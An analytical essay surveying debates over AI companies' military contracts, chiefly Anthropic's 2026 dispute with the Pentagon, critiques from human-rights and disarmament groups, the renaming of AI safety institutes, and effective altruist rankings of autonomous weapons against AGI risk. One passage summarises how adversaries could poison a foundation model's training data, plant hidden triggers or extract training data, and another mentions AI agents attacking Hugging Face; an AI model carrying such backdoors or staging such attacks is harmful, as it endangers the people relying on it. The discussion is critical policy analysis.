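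Until it does, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, although according to RedState they permit weapons development. He also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". But Lin cited press reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software.

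## Reactions to the military contracts

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 won praise from AI safety campaigners, human rights groups and employees of rival companies, but their reasons differed. Amodei had objected to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable to run them. Many disarmament campaigners think machines should never decide to kill people, however reliable they become. Some critics thought Anthropic should have refused more, since its terms let the military use Claude to help find targets as long as a person made the final decision.

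### The turn of 2024 and 2025

Some of the earliest objections came from the companies' own employees. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying military customers. They were worried about Google's cloud contract with Israel and argued that military work broke Google's published AI principles. This argument became much weaker nine months later, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons. In December 2024 some OpenAI employees also had doubts about their company's agreement with Anduril. They asked how OpenAI could be sure that its anti-drone technology would never help to shoot down aircraft with people in them.

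Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, accused the company of putting profit before safety when it dropped the pledge. Supporters of an American lead who wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI, as Amodei did in his 2024 essay, had little reason to object in general to democratic armies buying it.

Disarmament groups objected on much broader grounds. In an April 2025 submission to the United Nations for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Ray Acheson (2025) discussed AI's errors and biases, but also dehumanisation, privacy, environmental damage and war profiteering, which more accurate software would not address. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre made a similar complaint about the merging of the technology and defence industries, and asked whether pension savers were paying for it. Its examples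 included OpenAI's Pentagon contract of June 2025 and the executives of OpenAI, Meta and Palantir who became Army Reserve officers.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two AI researchers in Montreal, extended this criticism to their own profession in *The implicated scientist*, urging colleagues to refuse military funding where they can, even for basic research. They argue that such grants draw scientists and students into the Pentagon's plans, so that even people who never work on a weapon contribute to one. They cite a study in which the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related contracts rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Potential value is the most that contracts could pay out, so actual spending may have grown much less.

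### Support for Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter's request that the two companies "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. The signatories wanted their employers to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

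The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. At OpenAI, Altman signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Employees of rival companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

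In April, more than 560 Google employees went further and asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of all classified military operations. That would rule out work that Anthropic was glad to do, such as analysing foreign intelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), published on 27 February, commended Anthropic and OpenAI for insisting on meaningful human control. Tegmark added that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the two limits into law. Within hours, OpenAI illustrated his concern by announcing a contract that permitted all lawful uses.

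European law has the same gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, also thought the dispute showed the need for binding rules. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, published on 3 March, treated the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the United States was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

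Human Rights Watch also said that a January 2026 Pentagon memo appeared to remove the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If it did, OpenAI's contract offers less protection than it seems to, because the company signed it seven weeks after the memo.

### Unreliable or wrong

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) justified Anthropic's two limits differently. His objection to mass domestic surveillance would hold no matter how well the surveillance worked, but he left open the possibility of supplying fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable and had proper guardrails.

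Many of Amodei's admirers missed the distinction. One progressive commentator, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO 'Cannot in Good Conscience Accede' to Pentagon's AI Demand*, credited him with defending the principle of "no autonomous killer robots".

Effective altruists who discussed the statement online read it more closely. One thought Amodei was saying fairly plainly that autonomous weapons were premature rather than wrong, and that Anthropic would be happy to run them once the technology was ready. He worried that some Anthropic employees and signatories of the open letter disagreed with Amodei and hadn't noticed. The letter's wording makes the disagreement easy to miss, since a person can oppose killing "without human oversight" either for now or forever.

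Another participant opposed autonomous weapons because he thought they would give law-abiding democracies little advantage on the battlefield but would let dictators do without soldiers who might disobey. Someone else complained that people found fault with Anthropic whatever it did, without facing the hard choices it had to make.

In an interview quoted by Salon (2026), Amodei applied the same argument he had made about dictators to America's own constitutional protections. Better technology doesn't remove this danger and may increase it, because a weapon that reliably followed orders would be ideal for a coup. So Anthropic's objection is not purely about reliability, although Amodei seems to think proper oversight could deal with this problem too.

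Fourteen Catholic theologians and philosophers supported Anthropic in court while disagreeing with its reasoning. In their brief, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) described their opposition to autonomous weapons as one of principle, and therefore "more strident" than Anthropic's. Catholic just war doctrine requires someone to judge whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and whether the people under attack are legitimate targets. The theologians argue that these judgements take practical wisdom, which matching patterns in data can't replace. On this view, an autonomous weapon could never meet the conditions for a just act of war.

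Other supporters relied more on the technology's weaknesses. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), mentioned misidentified objects, biased training data and unpredictable behaviour. Human Rights Watch gave mostly similar reasons on 3 March. It said autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, would miss subtle clues to people's intentions and would harm some groups more than others. It also said it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did, an objection that might still apply to a weapon that rarely made mistakes.

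### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers

Suppose that soldiers fighting in a town mistake a civilian for a fighter in 5 of every 100 attacks, and an autonomous drone does so in 1 of every 100. Suppose also that the drone performs this well in real combat, against an enemy trying to fool it. Over 1,000 attacks, soldiers would kill 50 civilians by mistake and drones would kill 10.

Anthropic's main objection would no longer apply. With suitable oversight, the company could supply the drone's software without contradicting Amodei's statement, and might even think it had a duty to. Stop Killer Robots would still ban the drone, because its policy forbids any autonomous weapon that targets people. The theologians would object that nobody had judged whether each death was justified. FLI would also ban it, but mainly because of its consequences. Tegmark wrote that such weapons should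 be illegal "even if they could be made effective", because they could accidentally escalate conflicts and would spread to terrorists and other enemies. A cheap drone that could tell people apart so well would also be highly effective for assassination.

The obvious objection to a ban is that 40 more civilians would die. Someone who opposes the drone on principle can accept this, as people accept that banning torture may sometimes lead to deaths. But the calculation assumes that the army attacks equally often with either method. If drones made attacking so easy that the army carried out 6,000 attacks instead of 1,000, they would kill 60 civilians by mistake. Because the drone is five times as accurate, it saves civilians only if the number of attacks grows less than fivefold.

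An army could also get much of the benefit of accurate software while leaving the decision to kill to humans. A soldier could choose every target, and the drone's only power would be to refuse to fire when it recognised a civilian. This would be slower and would need a radio link that an enemy could jam, but it weakens the argument that the software has to make the decision.

### AI that helps people choose targets

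*US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (Borzou, 2026) reported that the Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused to allow. Some human rights groups thought the dispute distracted people from what the military was already doing. Armies use AI to search through intelligence and recommend targets for an officer to approve or reject, which neither of Anthropic's limits covers.

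In a brief supporting neither side, four American and international organisations, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, told the San Francisco court that a ban on full autonomy does not go far enough. Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) summarises their argument. The groups argued that AI can shorten the process of finding, tracking and killing someone from days or weeks to seconds, so that human approval becomes little more than a formality. They accused the Pentagon of using Claude to help commit war crimes in Iran, where the war had killed an estimated 1,200 civilians by mid-March. Tech Justice Law and its partners repeated the point about the ban in a later brief.

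They also criticised Anthropic's limit on surveillance because it protects only Americans. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses AI companies of treating users elsewhere as "acceptable collateral". A reader from outside the United States had made the same objection in the effective altruists' discussion, and even the participant who was tired of attacks on Anthropic agreed that a victim's nationality did not matter.

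On 16 June 2026 Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, demanding much more than Anthropic had. The groups call on governments to stop using AI for targeting, stop exporting AI targeting systems, and disclose how they already use AI in combat. They want companies to turn down contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They reject a "human in the loop" as a solution, at least with present technology.

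The statement's main evidence comes from Iran and Gaza. The United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 48 hours of the war, and an NBC investigation found that Claude and the Maven targeting system had helped support the attacks. The statement also cites Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, three systems Israel has used in Gaza to help select or track targets.

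The figure of 2,000 shows how fast the campaign was, but not how many targets the software suggested or whether officers without it would have killed fewer civilians. The signatories admit that much about AI's role is unclear. Their argument about human approval is more convincing. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target can approve 180 an hour, but has no time to ask where the information came from or who else is in the building. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) adds that, in recent wars, software of this kind may have made operators less able and willing to show restraint. It concludes that language models should probably be "nowhere near" decisions about targets for the foreseeable future.

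The Dutch peace organisation PAX and Privacy International examined the whole industry in a report published the same month. According to Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, the main findings are that technology companies and arms makers are merging into a new military-industrial complex, that companies have abandoned their own ethical limits, and that AI that recommends targets makes meaningful human control impossible. The evidence is an overview of military contracts held by 17 companies, from chipmakers such as Nvidia to Microsoft, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. The two organisations chose mostly the biggest suppliers, so the contracts show how deeply those companies are involved, but they can't show what officers do with the AI's recommendations.

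PAX wants a future in which algorithms do not make life-and-death decisions. The report calls for binding international rules on military AI and on the companies that supply it. It includes Nvidia, whose sales to China worry supporters of export controls. PAX and Privacy International also worry about the company's part in Western wars.

| | Autonomous weapon that often hits civilians | Autonomous weapon more accurate than soldiers | AI recommends targets and an officer approves each one |
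|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses | Might supply it | Allows |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban | Ban | Allowed under meaningful human control |
| Stop Killer Robots | Ban if it targets people | Ban if it targets people | Outside its proposed treaty |
| Amnesty International and co-signatories | Halt | Halt, at least for now | Halt, at least for now |

The signatories of the joint statement say several times that they are describing the technology as it is now. They would let governments export AI for other kinds of military decisions once real accountability and human control became possible. Some of their objections are therefore closer to Anthropic's than their demands suggest, though they also insist that a decision to kill must never be just a matter of accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation.

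### Whether a supplier can set limits from inside

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company can influence how the military uses AI only by working with it. On their argument, a company that refuses cannot write limits into a contract, and the Pentagon will buy from someone less careful.

At first, events supported this argument. Claude worked on classified networks for more than a year while Anthropic kept both of its limits. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) observed that Claude was the only AI model on several classified systems, which gave the company some leverage but also made it easier to pressure. Anthropic's refusal also made the Pentagon's demands public. The criticism that followed led OpenAI to strengthen the surveillance clause in its contract, which would probably not have happened if Anthropic had never worked for the Pentagon.

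The leverage didn't last, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. In February an official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual guardrails for Pentagon work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). Constantin reported that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department needed to use software "in an unconstrained way".

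It is also hard to find a military operation that Anthropic's limits prevented. The Pentagon said it did not want to do what the limits prohibited, and they did not stop it from using Claude in the war with Iran. Amnesty International and its co-signatories conclude that companies may have little say once they sign a military contract. The signatories also cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their normal terms of service in contracts with Israel.

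Microsoft is a partial counterexample. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that a campaign by its workers helped persuade the company to reduce its ties with the Israeli military, after journalists revealed that the army was storing surveillance data about Palestinians on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could influence the military because it was a supplier, but it did so by withdrawing services, which puts little pressure on an army that can easily buy them elsewhere.

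The employee letter "We Will Not Be Divided" proposed to solve this problem by having the companies refuse together. If every company with a leading model had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to comply. But it needed only one company to agree to its terms, and the official who spoke to Axios said that one of Anthropic's three rivals had already accepted "all lawful purposes" by mid-February, before the letter appeared.

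## The anti-militarist critique of AI safety as national security

Most objections to the military contracts concerned what armed forces might do with AI, but some critics also object to treating AI safety as a branch of national security. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since 1915, rejects every military use of AI. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the power of technology companies, don't reject every military use, but they think talk of an arms race lets companies avoid the tests that dangerous machines normally have to pass.

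### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* in the late 1990s. In their account, someone with authority first declares that something people value, such as their country, won't survive unless the government acts. An audience of legislators, officials or voters then has to accept the claim. Finally, the government does things that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as acting in secret or without consultation.

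After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush told Americans that their way of life had come under attack. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, and the government held some suspects for years without trial. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorists do, but no president has asked for emergency powers to prevent accidents. The theory explains how a claim of danger changes what a government can do, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Later scholars added that a government's powers can also shift quietly, through changes in which agency does a job and who sees the results.

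The 2023 statement on extinction warned that AI could endanger all of humanity, while Amodei's warnings about China concern the survival of democracies. Rival governments have a reason to cooperate against a danger to everyone, but they have a reason to compete if they fear each other. Warning of a danger to humanity can still help people who mainly want to beat China, because it makes AI seem too important to leave to a rival.

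### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both governments renamed them in 2025. Britain went first, on 14 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes his promise to protect people from those who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a change that eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called a significant departure from its original mandate.

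Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The renamed institute therefore kept the concern about losing control of AI but dropped the one about bias.

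In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the institute might examine military AI but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The British government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in its press release on the transition, though that doesn't show that the institute was lenient with the company.

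The American renaming fits the theory less well. On 3 June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was in effect accusing others of securitising AI to regulate it. The department said the centre would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assess rivals' AI and help ensure American dominance of technical standards. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission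 had survived because both parties supported it.

Security officials gained more control in 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. The centre continued testing internally. By late October the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped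 publishing research.

The halt to publication is better evidence of exceptional measures than either name change, because it took information about a public danger out of public view. The 2022 export controls, which the government imposed without waiting for public comments, are another example of such measures.

Congress has accepted that AI is dangerous more readily than it has accepted the secrecy. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law. In October two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the administration for mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The bill and the senators' request are ordinary political responses to a serious problem, so the securitisation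 of AI in the United States is only partial.

### WILPF's case against all military AI

WILPF would object to military AI even if Congress openly debated every use of it. In WILPF's April 2025 submission to the United Nations, Acheson calls prohibition "the only responsible path" and treats profit and arms racing as causes of the violence, not side effects of a technology that better rules could control.

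The argument starts from the scholar Elke Schwarz's claim that AI is expansionist. It needs ever more data, its makers look for ever more tasks, and each new task brings in money. A company that sells surveillance for a border can therefore sell similar products to police and then to armies. Acheson argues that rules won't stop this expansion, because the companies subject to them want the profits and power it brings.

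Acheson's main example is the weapons company Anduril. It began in 2017 with border security contracts and installed surveillance systems around American military bases. It later won a contract for towers on the Mexican border, then others for surveillance and attack drones. By early 2025 it was planning a billion-dollar factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year.

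Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023. Three companies received about $28 billion in contracts from military budgets between 2018 and 2022, with $13.5 billion going to Microsoft, $10.2 billion to Amazon and $4.3 billion to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Acheson also describes military AI projects in France, South Korea, India, Britain and China to show that the problem isn't only American.

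These examples show that companies profit from military AI and expand into new kinds of force, but not that profit created the demand. France's military AI agency is a state body with a budget of €300 million a year, and it plans to design its own algorithms. Fear of falling behind other countries probably explains the agency better than profit does. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a government that fears falling behind buys more, and companies that sell weapons have a reason to encourage that fear.

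Acheson agrees with Tegmark that an arms race is dangerous but describes a different danger. The submission quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI weapons are dangerous "exactly because AI is a bit crap", not because it is all-powerful. Beyond arms control, WILPF wants engineers to pledge never to work on military AI, banks and pension funds to stop investing in it, and governments to cut the number of data centres, which would mean using less AI of every kind.

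### Why AI Now thinks general-purpose models are unfit for war

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that governments worried about the wrong military uses of AI. The policy debate centred on whether a model might one day help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and finding targets. President Biden's order on AI safety required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but almost no existing model was that large, and the requirement did not cover military uses of smaller ones.

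Their technical objection concerns foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A military supplier normally has to document where every part came from and who worked on it. No developer can do this for a model trained on a vast collection of web pages and on ratings by many workers. An enemy could add misleading pages to the training data or plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later. Attackers can also recover some of the training data by asking the model questions, which is dangerous if the data includes personal details that would help someone find and kill people.

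An army could build its own model from data it trusts. Khlaaf and colleagues think this might reduce the risk of tampering, but the model would still make mistakes and leak data. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

### What counts as safe

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones under the same names.

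Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target of 0.1. Engineers can then test a reactor against the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now choose the acceptable risk themselves, often without giving a number.

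| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from causing harm where people use it | Keeping a model's goals and abilities within bounds in general |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a set level of risk in a particular use | A way to set targets, or to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
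| Red-teaming | Staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Trying to make a model produce harmful answers |

If an army wants to use a model to pick targets, a high score on general puzzles is little evidence that the model can tell a combatant from a farmer in a damaged town. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, because no single test could show that vehicles in general are safe.

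Their evidence from warfare comes mostly from Gaza. They cite reports that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. Another algorithm used data from phone towers to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

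Errors also build up when one system passes its results to the next. Suppose software transcribes a call, translates it, identifies the speaker and locates him, and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). That is a failure rate of about 19%, while even the lowest of the four standard levels for safety equipment allows at most 10%. Officers may catch some of the mistakes, but not if they have only seconds to check each target.

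This is a strong case for testing each military use separately, but weaker evidence that AI safety caused the problem. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems are not foundation models, as *Mind the Gap* acknowledges. Khlaaf and Myers West also do not show that any army approved a system because a company had misused the term "safety case". General tests of a model's abilities are also useful for finding dangers that do not depend on military use, such as whether the model can help a stranger make nerve gas.

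The paper also treats the AI safety field as more united than it is. Tegmark, for example, wants developers to quantify the risk of AGI before they release it. Khlaaf and Myers West distrust predictions about AGI, but they could hardly object to this requirement.

*Mind the Gap* warns that unreliable AI would weaken the United States against China, and argues that the Pentagon should keep its established safety standards. Acheson cites the paper approvingly, but its argument is not anti-militarist in WILPF's sense, because WILPF would reject a targeting system even if it passed every test.

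### Disarmament without pacifism

Most humanitarian disarmament campaigns accept that countries will have armies. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions banned particular weapons and left governments free to use others. The proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would do the same.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate, and with requirements for human supervision. It depends on neutrality to reach prisoners and wounded people on both sides of a war, so it tries to limit the harm from fighting without saying who should stop. Stop Killer Robots' proposed treaty is also limited, and would not prevent an army from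 using AI to plan supply routes or even to recommend targets.

WILPF helped lead the campaign from the start, although it wants much more than the campaign does. A partial ban can attract pacifists because it would save some lives and army lawyers because it would protect the laws of war. Their differences become important when the discussion moves beyond autonomous weapons. WILPF made its submission in response to a UN resolution requesting views specifically on other military uses of AI, and it called for prohibiting them all.

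### Whether a country under attack can refuse military AI

The war in Ukraine is the hardest case for WILPF's position. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails can decide whether an attack succeeds. If Ukraine gave up this software and Russia kept it, more of Ukraine's drones would miss their targets, while more Russian drones would get through.

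WILPF wants a global prohibition, but it also asks each government to stop using military AI and to ban its use in national law. Acheson's submission mentions Ukraine only briefly, mainly as an example of the harm military AI does, and doesn't explain how an invaded country should defend itself without it.

Anti-militarists can answer that nearly every government describes its weapons as defensive, which is how a security dilemma keeps going. They can add that the weapons don't stay in Ukraine. Acheson points out that Helsing, a European company whose AI-powered drones are in use there, is developing new systems with the French AI company Mistral for military use across Europe. These are good reasons to worry about the wider effects of arming Ukraine, but not reasons for Ukraine to disarm first. Ukraine's needs don't justify every military use of AI, however, and its need for drones that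 resist jamming is a poor argument for giving the Pentagon AI for "any lawful use".

AI Now's critique is easier to reconcile with Ukraine's position, because a country at war has good reason to want weapons that work. In combat, it quickly becomes clear whether a drone hit a tank, but it takes much longer to establish whether a man the drone killed was a civilian, so a country that needs weapons urgently still needs to test them carefully.

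### Whether safety needs the security agencies

Supporters of closer ties with security agencies argue that governments know things about nerve agents and cyberattacks that they can't publish, and that companies may be unwilling to show an unreleased model to anyone else. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Companies often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models were able to do.

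A recent chemistry test shows why some secrecy helps. Scale AI developed it with the American centre, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the data private so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance. The roughly 30 models it tested usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have harmful uses.

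Critics can reply that CAISI was already doing this kind of work, including classified testing, as a civilian agency that also published findings. Safety testers can get the access to secrets they need without security officials controlling what the testers publish. The centre's recent history also shows the risks of political control. In April 2026 its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked for their resignation. Some officials thought the reason was the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

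### Motives and evidence

A warning about AI can be true even if a company or agency stands to gain from it, and so can a claim that there is a race. Calling the warning securitisation doesn't refute it either, because securitisation theory can describe responses to real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

Khlaaf and Myers West reply that whoever makes a claim has to support it. They point out that a company can't prove its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" if it never defines the term. This is fair, but in April 2025 they also dismissed warnings about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That dismissal has been harder to defend, at least for hacking, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

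Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can question the experts and change the rules, though he accepted that this wasn't always possible. One can take this approach even if the danger is real. The bill to put the American testing centre into law and the senators' request for independent tests both fit it. Neither would satisfy WILPF, because the Pentagon could keep buying military AI.

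## How effective altruists rank autonomous weapons against AGI risk

Anti-militarists reject military AI outright, while effective altruists usually ask the narrower question of where one more dollar or one more person's career would do the most good. Those who have published an answer mostly rank the danger of losing control of AGI well above autonomous weapons. The size of the gap depends mainly on the estimated chance that AGI kills everyone.

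### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, developed the ranking method around 2013, and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt later turned it into a formula. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains the formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which it mostly wrote in 2017. The formula multiplies three factors:

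- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, also called tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they put into it.
- Neglectedness is how much an extra dollar adds, in percentage terms, to what people already spend. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million, but a 10% increase for one that spends $10 million.

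Written out, the value of an extra dollar is

Effective altruists often compare problems by estimating how much good an extra dollar would do, which is (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar). The three factors are called scale, solvability and neglectedness.

The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

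To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which comes to 800 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a treaty on autonomous weapons would save 1 million people if it worked perfectly.

| | AGI safety | Autonomous weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that a full solution would prevent | 800 million | 1 million |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 1% |
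| Current yearly spending | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected deaths prevented by an extra $1 million | 80,000 | 1,000 |

AGI safety scores 80 times higher than the treaty, even though the treaty is ten times more neglected. The table also implies that AGI safety work saves a life for $12.50, which is so implausibly low that the figures shouldn't be taken literally. 80,000 Hours itself recommends using such scores only to compare problems.

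AGI safety would still be eight times better if doubling the treaty campaign's resources solved 10% of the problem instead of 1%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that solvability usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The scores that 80,000 Hours uses for scale cover a much wider range, a factor of 100 million.

The chance of extinction affects the ranking much more. If it were one in 800 instead of one in ten, the two causes would tie, and below that the treaty would rank higher.

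Supporters of a treaty could argue instead that it would help prevent a war between great powers. To match a 10% chance of extinction from AGI, the treaty would have to prevent 80 million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025% and 1%. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even then the treaty would have to remove the whole risk. Smaller wars would add to the total, but a treaty on one kind of weapon would probably prevent only a fraction of them.

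Many effective altruists also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, which puts AGI risk even further ahead of autonomous weapons. But 80,000 Hours says in its list of the most pressing problems that AI would plausibly still come first for someone who cared only about people alive today, as long as they expected AGI to transform the world and thought it could arrive by 2030.

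### The published assessments

80,000 Hours has no separate entry for autonomous weapons on its main list. It discusses them mostly under great power conflict, which it has gradually come to consider more pressing. In 2020 it listed great power conflict among issues that might be as important as its top priorities but that it hadn't investigated enough. A 2023 summary of its profile *Great power conflict* recommended working on the issue but called it less pressing than the highest priorities, mainly because it seemed less neglected and harder to solve. The current profile counts it "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems".

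Both versions put the chance that war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05% to 2%. The current version has more on competition over AI. It describes making military AI safer as promising, but adds that working directly on the risks from AI may do more good. Its author guesses that reducing the chance of war is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount.

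Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has made the most detailed case for funding work on autonomous weapons. Ruhl (2022) presented it to effective altruists on 19 May 2022 in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* says the largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian harm and neglect the danger of escalation. It recommends that donors fund both research on that danger and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, which make misunderstandings less likely. It advises them to start with the countries most likely to use the weapons, and considers a ban "not the most tractable solution".

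So the report supports work on autonomous weapons but not disarmament campaigners' main demand. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* adds that progress may be easier on military AI than on AI safety in general, because the US government already sees military AI as a national security issue.

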